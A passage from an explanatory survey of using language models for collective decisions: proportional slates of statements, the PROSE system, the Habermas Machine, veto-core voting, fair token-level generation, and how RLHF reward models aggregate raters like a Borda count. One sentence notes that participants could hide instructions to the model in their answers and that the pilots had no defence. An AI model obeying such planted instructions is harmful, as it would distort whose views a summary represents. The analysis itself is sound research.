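Suppose everyone rates their own group's statements 4 out of 4, those who approve M rate it 2, and all other ratings are 0.

| Round | People not yet matched | Statement chosen | 20th-highest rating | People matched to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
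| 1 | 60 A, 30 B, 10 C | An A statement | 4 | 20 A |
| 2 | 40 A, 30 B, 10 C | An A statement | 4 | 20 A |
| 3 | 20 A, 30 B, 10 C | An A statement | 4 | 20 A |
| 4 | 30 B, 10 C | A B statement | 4 | 20 B |
| 5 | 10 B, 10 C | M | 2 | 10 B, 10 C |

In the first three rounds a B statement would have done equally well, but the final slate has the same make-up whichever comes first. In the last round, M can please all 20 people who are left, while neither a B nor a C statement can. Nobody needs to have proposed M beforehand, because the generative query is meant to find such a statement.

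Proportional approval voting (PAV) would choose the same combination from approvals alone, but it gives M credit for all 75 people who approve M, while BJR matches M only to the 20 people for whom the procedure found nothing better.

A short proof by contradiction shows that the procedure works. Suppose 20 people had a valid complaint because they all rate some statement at least 3 and their own matched statements below 3. All 20 were still available at the start of the round in which the first of them was matched, so some statement had a 20th-highest rating of at least 3. The statement chosen in that round must therefore also have had a 20th-highest rating of at least 3. The person matched to it rated it at least 3, which contradicts the complaint.

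### Why each person gets one statement

Extended JR also protects large groups, but it adds up what a person gets from every statement on the slate. Fish and colleagues show the problem with two people and a slate of two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and there are two vaguer statements that both people rate 2. Extended JR requires the vaguer pair, because it gives each person a total of 4, compared with 3 for the specific pair. BJR requires the specific pair, because each person is then matched to a statement they rate 3.

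Whether to add up the value a person gets from several items depends on what the items are for. In participatory budgeting, a resident can use both a park and a library, so adding their values makes sense. Here each statement is meant to express a person's whole view of the question, and two half-right summaries do not add up to an accurate one. A later version of *Generative Social Choice* notes that spreading people's claims over several statements would produce vague, inoffensive slates. BJR does not imply extended JR or the core, and neither of them implies BJR.

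### When not everyone fits in one prompt

A perfect generative query has to take into account everyone not yet matched. The versions of GPT-4 available in 2023 could process at most 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and a person's description could take hundreds. Later models accept longer prompts, but a national consultation could still exceed their limits.

Showing the model only small groups does not work in general. In the example, suppose the model could consider at most 16 people at a time. There might be one statement that all 100 people like and, for every set of 16 people, another that only those 16 like. The model could then answer every query with one of the narrow statements. Five of these would satisfy at most 80 people, leaving at least 20 without a statement they like, even though a single statement could have satisfied everyone. Larger groups make a solution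 possible but can require an impractical number of queries. With 10,000 people, five places and up to 1,250 people per query, the worst case takes about 10⁷² queries.

These cases arise only if there are a great many narrow statements, which is unlikely. Fish and colleagues measure how complicated opinions are by the VC dimension, a concept from learning theory. It is the size of the largest set of people in which every possible subset has a statement that appeals to its members and to nobody else in the set. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements closer to their own position, the VC dimension is only 4.

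When this number is limited, the model can work from a random sample in each round. The sample's size depends on the number of places and the complexity of opinion, but not on the size of the population. For five places, three dimensions and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the formula still gives about 12,000 people, times an unspecified constant. Sampling is therefore more useful for a country of millions than for a survey of 100. In their pilots, Fish and colleagues instead had a model condense each person's answers so that all 100 people's answers fitted into one prompt.

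### The first pilot: personalised chatbots

Different versions of the paper report different pilots, so its headline result may appear as 93 or 84 out of 100. The pilot in the 2023 version was about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and was part of OpenAI's grant programme for democratic input to AI.

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents, selected to reflect the population by age, gender and race. Participants answered four open questions and rated six example statements from "not at all" to "perfectly", according to how well each captured their full opinion. GPT-4 then produced five statements, each naming the most important rule for personalisation:

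- Give users control over the extent of personalisation and the data they supply.
- Let users choose whether the chatbot remembers their data.
- Put privacy and data security first.
- Avoid false or misleading information.
- Emphasise privacy and require consent for data collection.

Four of the five statements are about privacy or user control, which surprised the researchers. They checked the original answers by hand and found that 72 of the 100 participants had raised at least one of these themes unprompted, which makes four statements out of five plausible. However, 48 participants had mentioned truthfulness, which got only one statement. Most of these 48 had also mentioned privacy or control, and a person matched to a privacy statement is not entitled to another.

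A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximise the total rating. Seventy-five people said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Nobody rated another statement higher than their own, even though the groups had to be equal in size.

The test is the strongest evidence in the paper because it involved real people and no language model. But the researchers matched people only after seeing their ratings, and the participants had read at most a short introduction to the topic, so some may not have had detailed opinions that the statement could fail to capture. Among the seven who felt less well represented, four did not trust companies to respect privacy choices, and three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks. Neither view appears on the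 slate, and neither group was close to the quota of 20 in this sample.

### The second pilot: abortion

Abortion is a harder test because people's positions conflict. Fish and colleagues again used two samples of 100 US residents, this time selected to match the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. They recruited 110 people for each survey and removed responses that showed little effort or seemed to come from a language model.

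To check whether the slate was proportional, they grouped the people in the first sample by which of five example statements they had rated highest, splitting ties. They also had GPT-4o write a slate from a single prompt containing everyone's answers. The table groups the statements on both slates by position.

| Position | Participants | Statements from the procedure | Statements from a single prompt |
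|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, as a woman's own decision | 59.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Legal only in certain circumstances | 17.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Illegal | 15.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Legal early in pregnancy, restricted later | 8.3 | 0 | 1 |

The single prompt came closer to giving each position one statement, while the procedure allotted statements by group size. The procedure's three statements in favour of legal abortion are very similar. Their repetition shows how common the view is, but it takes up space that could have gone to the fourth position, whose group was too small to be entitled to a statement.

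After the second survey, Fish and colleagues again matched 20 people to each statement. On a seven-step scale, 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two grades. Only one person chose a grade below "well", the midpoint. The two pilots used different scales, so the drop from 93 to 84 does not show that the second slate was worse.

### How well the model answered

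For the chatbot pilot, Fish and colleagues tested the discriminative query by hiding one of each person's six ratings and asking GPT-4 to predict it from the other five and the person's written answers. Most of the 600 predictions were within one step of the real rating. The predictions tended towards the middle of the scale, but this matters little because the procedure uses only the order of the ratings.

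The generative query was harder. With a single prompt, the results depended on the prompt's wording and the order in which it listed people, and changing *r* had too little effect. For large groups, the statements tended to be bland. The researchers therefore had the model write several candidates, some for everyone and others for small groups, and used predicted ratings to pick the best.

*Generative Social Choice* compares four sources of candidate statements in 50 trials. Each trial drew 40 people at random and scored each candidate by its 20th-highest rating among them, as in the fourth round of the procedure. The most reliable method was to write for one person and the five others closest to them in opinion, and its statements always scored above 2.7 out of 4. But it produced the highest-scoring candidate in only about a third of the trials, so keeping all four sources helped. The scores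 are predictions, because the 40 people never saw the statements.

The predictions for this experiment cost about $500 at 2023 prices. Kraiczy and colleagues, who select existing simulations of people instead of searching for new statements, also note that generative queries take many model calls.

### A word limit and imperfect answers

The original procedure fixes the number of statements in advance but not their length, and its guarantee assumes perfect answers to its queries. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), addresses both weaknesses.

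The new version limits the total number of words and gives each person an equal share, much as the Method of Equal Shares does with money. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. The procedure first looks for statements that people would rate very highly. It adds one if enough people support it at that level, then sets aside as many of those supporters as the statement's length requires. When it finds no more such statements, it lowers the required rating. If nine out of ten people hold one view, statements of that view fill nine-tenths of the text.

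Boehmer and colleagues also prove how much the guarantee can weaken when answers are imperfect. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by one level in either direction. Suppose also the model finds statements with at least 85% as much support as the best one, but overestimates their ratings by up to one level and misses statements longer than 85% of the word limit. A group that would normally need 20 members may then need 28, and its members may have no valid complaint unless another statement beats their own by more than three levels.

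That is a weak guarantee on a six-level scale. No other procedure could reduce the three levels, because a prediction error can count twice, by making the assigned statement look better than it is and the alternative look worse. Results are usually better than the worst case. In simulations with these error settings, the most thorough version of the procedure met the original, exact guarantee in 55 of 100 cases.

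### Drug reviews and city improvements

Boehmer and colleagues built a working system, PROSE, which uses GPT-4o and needs only some writing from each person. They tested it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on comments by 41 people in a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Two of the review sets were about a birth control pill, one with equal numbers of every rating from 1 to 10 and the other with mostly extreme ratings.

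The table compares PROSE with four simpler methods. One was PROSE with five statements of any length, and another divided people into clusters and wrote a statement for each cluster. The other two used a single prompt, which included people's texts in one method but not in the other. The scores are averages, on a scale from 1 to 6, of how well people's matched statements captured their opinions.

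| Method | Birth control, even ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| PROSE with five statements | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Clustering | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| Single prompt with people's texts | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| Single prompt without them | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

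PROSE came first every time, although two of its 16 leads, both for the obesity drug, could be due to chance. For that drug, the model wrote a better slate without seeing any reviews than with them in the same prompt. PROSE did worse with a limit of five statements than with a word limit, even though the five-statement slates were two to three times as long. This was partly because five statements could not cover every view.

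Boehmer and colleagues also checked each slate against 100 alternative statements. Between 5% and 19% of these gave some group a valid complaint against PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods. The alternatives all came from PROSE's search, which may have favoured PROSE in the comparison.

GPT-4o, rather than people, rated these slates, using a different prompt from the one PROSE uses. The scores are also modest, since a 3 means that a statement captures most of a person's opinion but omits or contradicts part of it.

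The slates are rather fragmented. The one for the evenly rated birth control reviews has 14 statements. One is "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down," another differs from it only in its last words, and the final one is just "Disappointing." Slates fragment because a short statement can get strong support from a few people early on. Once those people are set aside, a longer statement that would have suited a larger group no longer has enough supporters.

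### Predictions in place of votes

The procedure relies on the model's predictions of what people would think. In both pilots, the people whose opinions shaped the slate never voted on it. If the model underestimates how much 20 people would like a statement, the procedure may pass over that statement, and the error will not be visible in the procedure's own figures.

Boehmer and colleagues compared their predictions with real votes by 51 participants in the Bowling Green discussion. For 84% of participants, the model gave higher average scores to statements they had voted for than to those they had voted against. This is better than chance, but telling agreement from disagreement is easier than judging which of two similar statements suits someone better. The system's predictions correlated only weakly with those used to evaluate it (0.13 across participants). Boehmer and colleagues take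 this as a sign that the evaluation was independent, but it could also mean that both sets of predictions are noisy.

Systematic errors are more worrying than noise. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) summarises doubts about "silicon samples", in which models predict survey answers from people's backgrounds and political beliefs. Critics have found a general "machine bias" and questioned how well models do in settings that are rare in their training data. Fish and colleagues give the model better evidence, since it reads what each person wrote about the question. They also used a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences, partly because that training can tilt a model towards the opinions of certain groups. But bias could still enter both when the model writes the candidate statements and when it predicts who will like them. Participants could also hide instructions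 to the model in their answers, and the pilots had no protection against this.

Fish and colleagues suggest replacing each generative query with a round in which people and models both propose statements and the participants vote. This would remove most of the dependence on predictions, but it would take much more of people's time. By contrast, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses simulations in which agents standing in for lawmakers evaluate a model's draft compromises over five rounds. A second survey like those in the pilots is a less demanding safeguard than live voting. It can reveal a bad slate before anyone uses it, but it is less likely to reveal a good statement that the model never wrote.

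### What the slate leaves undecided

The slate on abortion contains statements that abortion should be legal and one that it should be illegal in most cases, so a legislature would still have to choose between them. Boehmer and colleagues say that their work should at most inform decisions, not automate them.

The chatbot slate comes closer to a decision because a company could follow all five rules at once. The rules are compatible because people largely agreed; the procedure does not look for compatible statements. BJR depends only on how well each person's assigned statement fits them, not on what they think of the other four. The 20 people matched to the statement against abortion therefore count as well represented, even though they were very critical of the three statements in favour of it.

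A slate is therefore better suited to describing opinion than to settling a dispute. Producing a single text requires a different approach. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), for example, proposes a method that generates one statement by treating the choice of each token as a collective decision.

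## The Habermas Machine: one statement for a whole group

A slate can contain opposing statements, but a group that wants to act together may need one text that all its members can accept. In October 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, a system for writing such texts. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with thousands of people in the United Kingdom.

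### From five opinions to one statement

The procedure combines two language models with several rounds of voting:

1. Up to five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. The second model, called a reward model, predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The Schulze rule turns the predicted rankings into one winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
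5. The participants rank these four statements themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the group's initial statement.
6. Each participant writes a critique of it.
7. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank the best of them.
8. The participants choose between the initial statement and the winning revision.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper by part of the same team, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) put the whole process at about 15 minutes per question. Participants talk only to the machine, never to each other.

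Most of the votes are predictions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system infers how much each person would like each draft instead of asking them. When the developers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the predicted elections were the main reason people liked its statements. The human vote in step 5 can correct some wrong predictions, but it cannot bring back a good draft that the system discarded in step 4.

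Tessler and colleagues also warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. Such a person's predicted ballot could be partly wrong even if the system counted it fairly. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

### The Schulze rule

The Schulze rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Its special feature matters only when majorities form a cycle, as they do among these nine people:

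| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q |

P beats Q by 6 to 3, Q beats R by 7 to 2, and R beats P by 5 to 4, so each statement loses once. The Schulze rule also counts indirect victories, each of which is as strong as its weakest step. P beats R indirectly through Q with a strength of 6, the number of votes for P over Q. R's direct victory over P has a strength of only 5, so P ranks ahead of R. P also ranks ahead of Q, because its direct victory has a strength of 6 while Q's indirect victory through R has a strength of 5, so P wins. With three statements, the rule amounts to ignoring the narrowest majority in the cycle.

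The developers chose this rule because it is clone-proof, meaning extra copies of a statement do not help or harm it. This is useful when a language model writes several drafts that say almost the same thing. But the guarantee holds only if every voter treats the copies alike, and near-copies can still change the result.

### The British experiments

In the *Science* paper, the 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by people playing the role of mediator, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, puts the share who preferred them at more than 56%, so the advantage was modest. The machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

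Groups were less divided after using the machine than before. Merely sharing opinions with each other did not have this effect. Most participants said they had influenced the outcome, and hardly any felt pressure to adopt a particular view.

To find out whose opinions shaped a statement, the researchers converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then estimated which mixture of the members' opinions came closest to the group statement. The majority and the minority had weight roughly in proportion to their size before the critiques, but the minority had more than that afterward. This may be because people who dislike a statement have more to say against it, and the machine responds to what they write.

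The researchers trained the system on data from 2,110 people recruited online, a sample that underrepresented people over 65. They then tested it in a citizens' assembly whose members matched the UK population. The system worked about as well there, and on some topics separate groups shifted in the same direction.

All these groups had five members at most. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that in a much larger group, a system that seeks approval might produce short, bland statements. To avoid this, they suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could check the text at each stage, but the view of a scattered minority might be dropped early. If a tenth of the residents share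 an unusual view, the average table has one of them, and the other nine people can outvote that person.

### Is acceptable wording the same as agreement?

Critics question whether people who approve the same text have agreed on anything. Zaghouani summarises several of their arguments. Volpe draws on Habermas's own theory to argue that deliberation need not aim at consensus and that a system built to maximise approval may undermine people's freedom to work out their views together. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, voting rule and goal reflects a particular idea of what deliberation is for. A common theme is that people need to be able to trace and challenge how a text represents them, not just approve it.

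CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experiments as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The Habermas Machine removes most of these relationships because its users never meet.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, distinguishes agreement on a conclusion from a shared understanding of how different considerations lead to different conclusions. People may understand exactly why they disagree about a policy, or accept the same sentence for incompatible reasons. In 1,980 simulated discussions, each among five AI agents, Flechtner found that the discussions were polite and well argued but improved this shared understanding only slightly. The Habermas Machine works with real people's opinions, so the simulations provide little direct evidence about it. The distinction still applies, because neither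 approval ratings nor shifts in opinion show whether people understand each other's reasons.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" in a sense borrowed from linguistics, for propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them. A statement of common ground could also say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They describe the machine's texts as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject, not as binding policy.

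This answers the objection that the machine replaces political decisions, as long as organisers use it that way. It describes the original experiments less convincingly, because their statements typically used the form "We believe", which a reader would take as a report of shared belief. The drop in division suggests that some of the agreement was real, but a text that also listed the remaining disagreements would be less likely to mislead.

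### What a majority can still do

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to the voting rule itself. The Schulze rule follows the majority, even when that majority is small and the minority objects strongly. In the earlier example of 100 people, it selects group A's favourite statement, which none of the 40 people in B and C approve, over the compromise M.

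This problem remains even though minorities usually affected the text in the experiments, because that result is an average and does not guarantee influence to any particular minority. Part of the influence came from the first model, which tends to write conciliatory drafts. If all the drafts are moderate, even a rule that ignores the minority will pick a moderate one.

Chooi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and 51% slightly prefer the insulting one, the Schulze rule selects the insult. This can happen because the rule is clone-proof, so the 99 neutral statements together count for no more than one.

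### The proportional veto core

Instead of the Schulze rule, Chooi and colleagues propose a guarantee that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group the power to block statements in proportion to its size. A group can block a statement if there is a set of other statements that every member prefers to it, and the set's share of all statements is larger than the share of people outside the group. The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no group can block.

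Suppose a language model writes ten statements for the 100 people. The 40 people outside A can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of other statements to it and that set is large enough. Since the rest of the population is 60%, the set must contain more than 60% of the statements, which means at least seven. If all 40 have the same bottom three, they can block any of those three, because they all prefer the other seven. It is not enough for a statement to be in all 40 people's bottom three if the other two differ from person to person.

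If three of the ten are A statements and the other seven are versions of M, the 40 can block all three A statements. The 60 members of A cannot block M, because they would need five statements that they all prefer to it. There are only three A statements, so a version of M wins.

Smaller groups can block fewer statements. B's 30 members would have to agree that eight statements are better than the one they want to block. C's ten members can't block anything on their own, because all ten statements, including the one they want to block, would have to be better than it. If there were 100 statements instead of ten, C's members would need 91 better statements, so they could block the nine they all like least.

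In the example with the insult, any two of the 100 voters can block it if they both prefer the neutral statements. Two voters can block a statement if they both prefer more than 98% of the statements to it, and the neutral ones make up 99%.

In *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) explain why vetoes suit joint statements. Guests at a buffet can ignore the dishes they dislike, so each guest only needs to find something to eat. But when a university department adopts ten binding rules for supervising doctoral students, everyone has to follow all ten. Giving each group its favourite rules could also produce a code that contradicts itself. They therefore extend the veto core to slates, so that no group has to accept too many items it dislikes.

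Moulin proved that with a finite list of options, at least one always survives. This is no longer certain with a language model, which can write endless statements. For every statement there might be a slightly better one that everyone prefers, so every statement would be blocked. Chooi and colleagues avoid this by adding an error margin, *ε*, to the share of statements that a group must prefer to a given statement in order to block it. With a margin of 0.1, the 40 people must prefer more than 70% of what the model would write, instead of more than 60%. For any margin above zero, some statements always survive.

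### Striking out statements

A simple procedure finds such a statement:

1. Ask the model for a large number of statements.
2. Pick a person at random and strike out the remaining statement that this person likes least.
3. Repeat step 2 until one statement is left.

A small case shows why the people who took part cannot block the survivor. Suppose nine people each strike out a different one of ten statements. Four of them could block the survivor only if they all preferred more than 5/9 of the ten statements to it, which means at least six. But each of the four could have struck out the survivor and chose another statement instead, which they must have liked less. The statements they all prefer to the survivor therefore exclude those four and the survivor itself, leaving at most five.

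The survivor must also be acceptable to people who never took part. Chooi and colleagues prove that it probably is, if the number of statements is at least

(8/*ε*²) × ln[(32/(*ε*²*δ*)) × ln(32/(*ε*²*δ*))],

where *δ* is the accepted risk of failure and ln is the natural logarithm. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 10,800 statements and almost as many turns at striking one out.

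The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so the number is the same for a town and a continent. The accuracy of an opinion poll likewise depends on how many people are asked and hardly at all on how many live in the country. A large population contains too many possible groups for any sample to represent them all accurately, but the proof needs only one group for each sampled statement. If some group in the whole population can block a statement, the sample only has to contain roughly the right share of that group and of the statements it prefers. The group's members in the sample can then block the statement too, so it cannot be the survivor.

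A margin of 0.1 is too large to protect small groups. To block a statement, C's ten members would have to prefer more than 100% of the others to it, which is impossible, so they get no guarantee. Halving the margin to 0.05 lets them block a statement if they prefer more than 95% of the others, but it raises the number of statements to about 47,900.

Much of this effort goes into recognising a good statement rather than writing one. Thirty statements are enough for a 95% chance of including one that meets the guarantee, again for a margin of 0.1. The 16 drafts in one round of the Habermas Machine would include one at least 81% of the time if they were random samples. But Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can reliably identify that statement unless the number of samples grows with 1/*ε*², as it does here.

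People could not carry out the full procedure by hand, because the first person would have to find their least favourite among 10,800 statements. Comparing two statements at a time makes each question easy, but the whole process then takes about 58 million comparisons. A model would have to predict most of the answers, which brings back the problem of wrong predictions. The alternative is to use smaller samples, which may often be enough in practice.

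### Six topics and 100 simulated voters

To test how the voting rules perform on small samples, Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play 100 people with different backgrounds and political views. For each of six topics, it wrote one statement from each person's point of view and ranked all 100 statements as each person would. The voting rules used only 20 people's rankings of 20 of the statements. Chooi and colleagues then measured how large an error margin each winner needed to be safe from every group among all 100 people, so lower scores are better.

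The table gives these margins in percentage points. "Veto rule" is a version of the striking-out procedure that treats all voters alike instead of putting them in a random order. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices.

| Rule | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.47 |
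| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 1.28 |
| Statement picked at random | 6.09 | 1.80 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 3.37 |

The veto rule did almost perfectly with a fifth of the voters and statements. Plurality did worse than picking at random on every topic, probably because a statement can win with a few devoted supporters while most people dislike it. The rules ranked in the same order on data from real elections.

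Schulze's average is about ten times the veto rule's but still less than half a percentage point. On these topics, the Habermas Machine's rule would rarely have chosen a statement that a group could block by more than a narrow margin. The main reason to use the veto rule is therefore what could happen in a badly divided group. The simulated voters may be less divided than real ones, since one model wrote all the statements and rankings.

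Chooi and colleagues also asked a model to write a common-ground statement without a vote. Given either the 20 statements with the voters' rankings or only the voters' personal descriptions, it averaged a little over 0.5 points, close to Schulze. But it did much worse when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, a model given only the topic scored 27.8, compared with 17.5 for a random statement and 0.13 for the veto rule. Adding the voters' descriptions reduced the model's score to 10.7. The model seems to have written a statement that suited the general public rather than these voters.

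### Fairness word by word

The veto rule, like the Schulze method, chooses among finished texts. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Carter Blair and Kate Larson argue that this leaves too much power to the model that writes them. Their method applies a fairness rule while the model writes the text.

The method represents each person by a language model that has read that person's opinion. At each point in the text, this model gives every possible next word a probability, and a high probability means that the word suits the person's view. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the person's score for the whole statement. In Blair and Larson's example, one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear power. The statement begins "We should", and the method considers whole phrases instead of single words:

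| Continuation | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.56 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The method picks the statement whose lowest score is highest, which in this example is the diverse portfolio. Real texts have far too many possible continuations to check them all, so the method uses beam search. It keeps the four most promising unfinished texts, extends each one, keeps the best four results, and repeats.

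Blair and Larson tested this on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured the text's perplexity for the worst-off member of each group. Perplexity is lower, which is better, when that person's model assigns higher probability to the words in the text.

| Method | Worst-off member's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four steps ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
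| Habermas Machine rebuilt with Llama 3.1 | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The comparison strongly favours the new method, because beam search looks for statements that minimise the same quantity that the test measures. The original machine's statements also came from a different model, Chinchilla, and Llama may have assigned its style a low probability whatever the content. No people judged the results. In a separate test with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the scores correlated only weakly with people's own ratings, although the correlation rose when the model was given more of each opinion. The results show that the search works, but they do not yet show that people would prefer its statements.

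Raising the lowest score also has a drawback in large groups. One person with an extreme view can change the text as much as a hundred people could, whereas the veto core gives each group influence in proportion to its size.

Blair and Larson prove a proportional guarantee only for a version that returns a lottery over statements. This version chooses the probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected scores. If 60 people accept only one statement and 40 accept only another, it draws the first with a probability of 60% and the second with 40%. No group could then do better by assigning its share of the probability to other statements. This is fair before the draw, but the draw still leaves all 100 people with one text, which either 40 or 60 of them reject. The guarantee also covers only the statements the method considers, and there may be a better one outside them.

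### Who supplies the statements?

The veto core has a similar limit, because a group's power to block depends on which statements the model writes. Suppose again that it writes ten, some of them A statements and the rest interchangeable versions of M:

| A statements | Versions of M | Can the 40 outside A block the A statements? | Can A's 60 members block M? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
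| 3 | 7 | Yes | No | M |
| 4 | 6 | No | No | Both |
| 5 | 5 | No | Yes | A statements |

Adding two more A statements reverses the result, even though nobody's opinion changes from one row to the next. The Schulze rule would select an A statement in every row.

The people who write the model's instructions can therefore influence the outcome. If they ask for compromises, the model will produce many versions of M, and the minority can block A's statements. If they ask it to write from the point of view of randomly chosen members, as Chooi and colleagues did in their simulations, about six of the ten statements will be A's. A can then block everything else, including M. The veto core would still protect the other 40 people from any A statements they all find much worse than the rest, but it would not give them a compromise.

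Neither source is neutral. Sampling from the members' own views reflects the population, but it gives a majority an advantage before anyone votes. Asking for compromises assumes that the group should compromise, which may be what it is trying to decide. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model trained for the task, or one without the usual final stages of training, since such models appear to be more politically moderate. But the test with conservative voters showed that a moderate model is not necessarily fair.

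Participants could also supply statements themselves. In *Habermolt* (2026), a system inspired by the Habermas Machine, an AI agent represents each person and can propose a new group statement if an important position seems to be missing, so no single model controls the list. Under a veto rule, however, open submission would reward groups for adding many versions of their own statement. A clone-proof rule like Schulze's is meant to prevent this. Organisers who want proportional vetoes would have to limit how many statements each person can add, or choose the source of the statements before anyone knows which ones it will produce.

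## Training one AI model on many people's comparisons

The Habermas Machine predicts how a few people would rank some drafts and then picks one text. Chatbot developers use similar predictions to shape every answer a model gives. Their standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in three steps:

1. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer.
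2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It gives every answer a number, its reward.
3. They train the chatbot to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two rewards into a prediction:

probability that a rater prefers *x* to *y* = e^*r*(*x*) / (e^*r*(*x*) + e^*r*(*y*))

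A rater is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal rewards, and has a 73% chance of preferring a response whose reward is higher by 1. The formula doesn't include the rater's identity, so the reward model must use one set of rewards for all raters, even when they disagree.

### Why pooling raters amounts to a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count if raters compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each answer any reward. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one, because if the prediction were too low, raising that answer's reward would improve the fit. Answers with higher rewards also have higher predicted win rates, so the rewards rank answers by their real win rates, which are Borda counts on a different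 scale.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers. A is direct, B adds a short caveat and C adds a long one. Sixty raters rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. A beats both others by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda count gives B 140 points, A 120 and C 40. The best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
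|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model ranks B above A, although A beat B in the comparisons. It gives each answer a single number, so it cannot reproduce all three results, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's reward.

Training can then turn a small lead into near certainty. In theory, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*strength* × *reward*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original model writes the three answers equally often, a strength of 1 makes it write B 51% of the time, and a strength of 10 raises that to 95%.

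B may be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last. It gives people more satisfaction on average than A if A's supporters like it almost as much, and less if they barely tolerate it, but the comparisons are the same in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose estimating a range of possible rewards for each answer, because a wide range can reveal such hidden disagreements.

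Many developers process the votes before fitting the reward model to them. Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that several prominent projects first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. This produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Preparing the data this way reverses the outcome in the example and puts A first.

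*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a more favourable result, that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when only one person judges each pair. But the "majority" on each pair is then that one person, who may disagree with most of the other raters.

### Paraphrases and false answers

The Borda winner also depends on which other answers are on the list. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. Adding a paraphrase of A to the original list can also make A win. If everybody ranks the paraphrase just below A, A gets 220 points and B gets 180.

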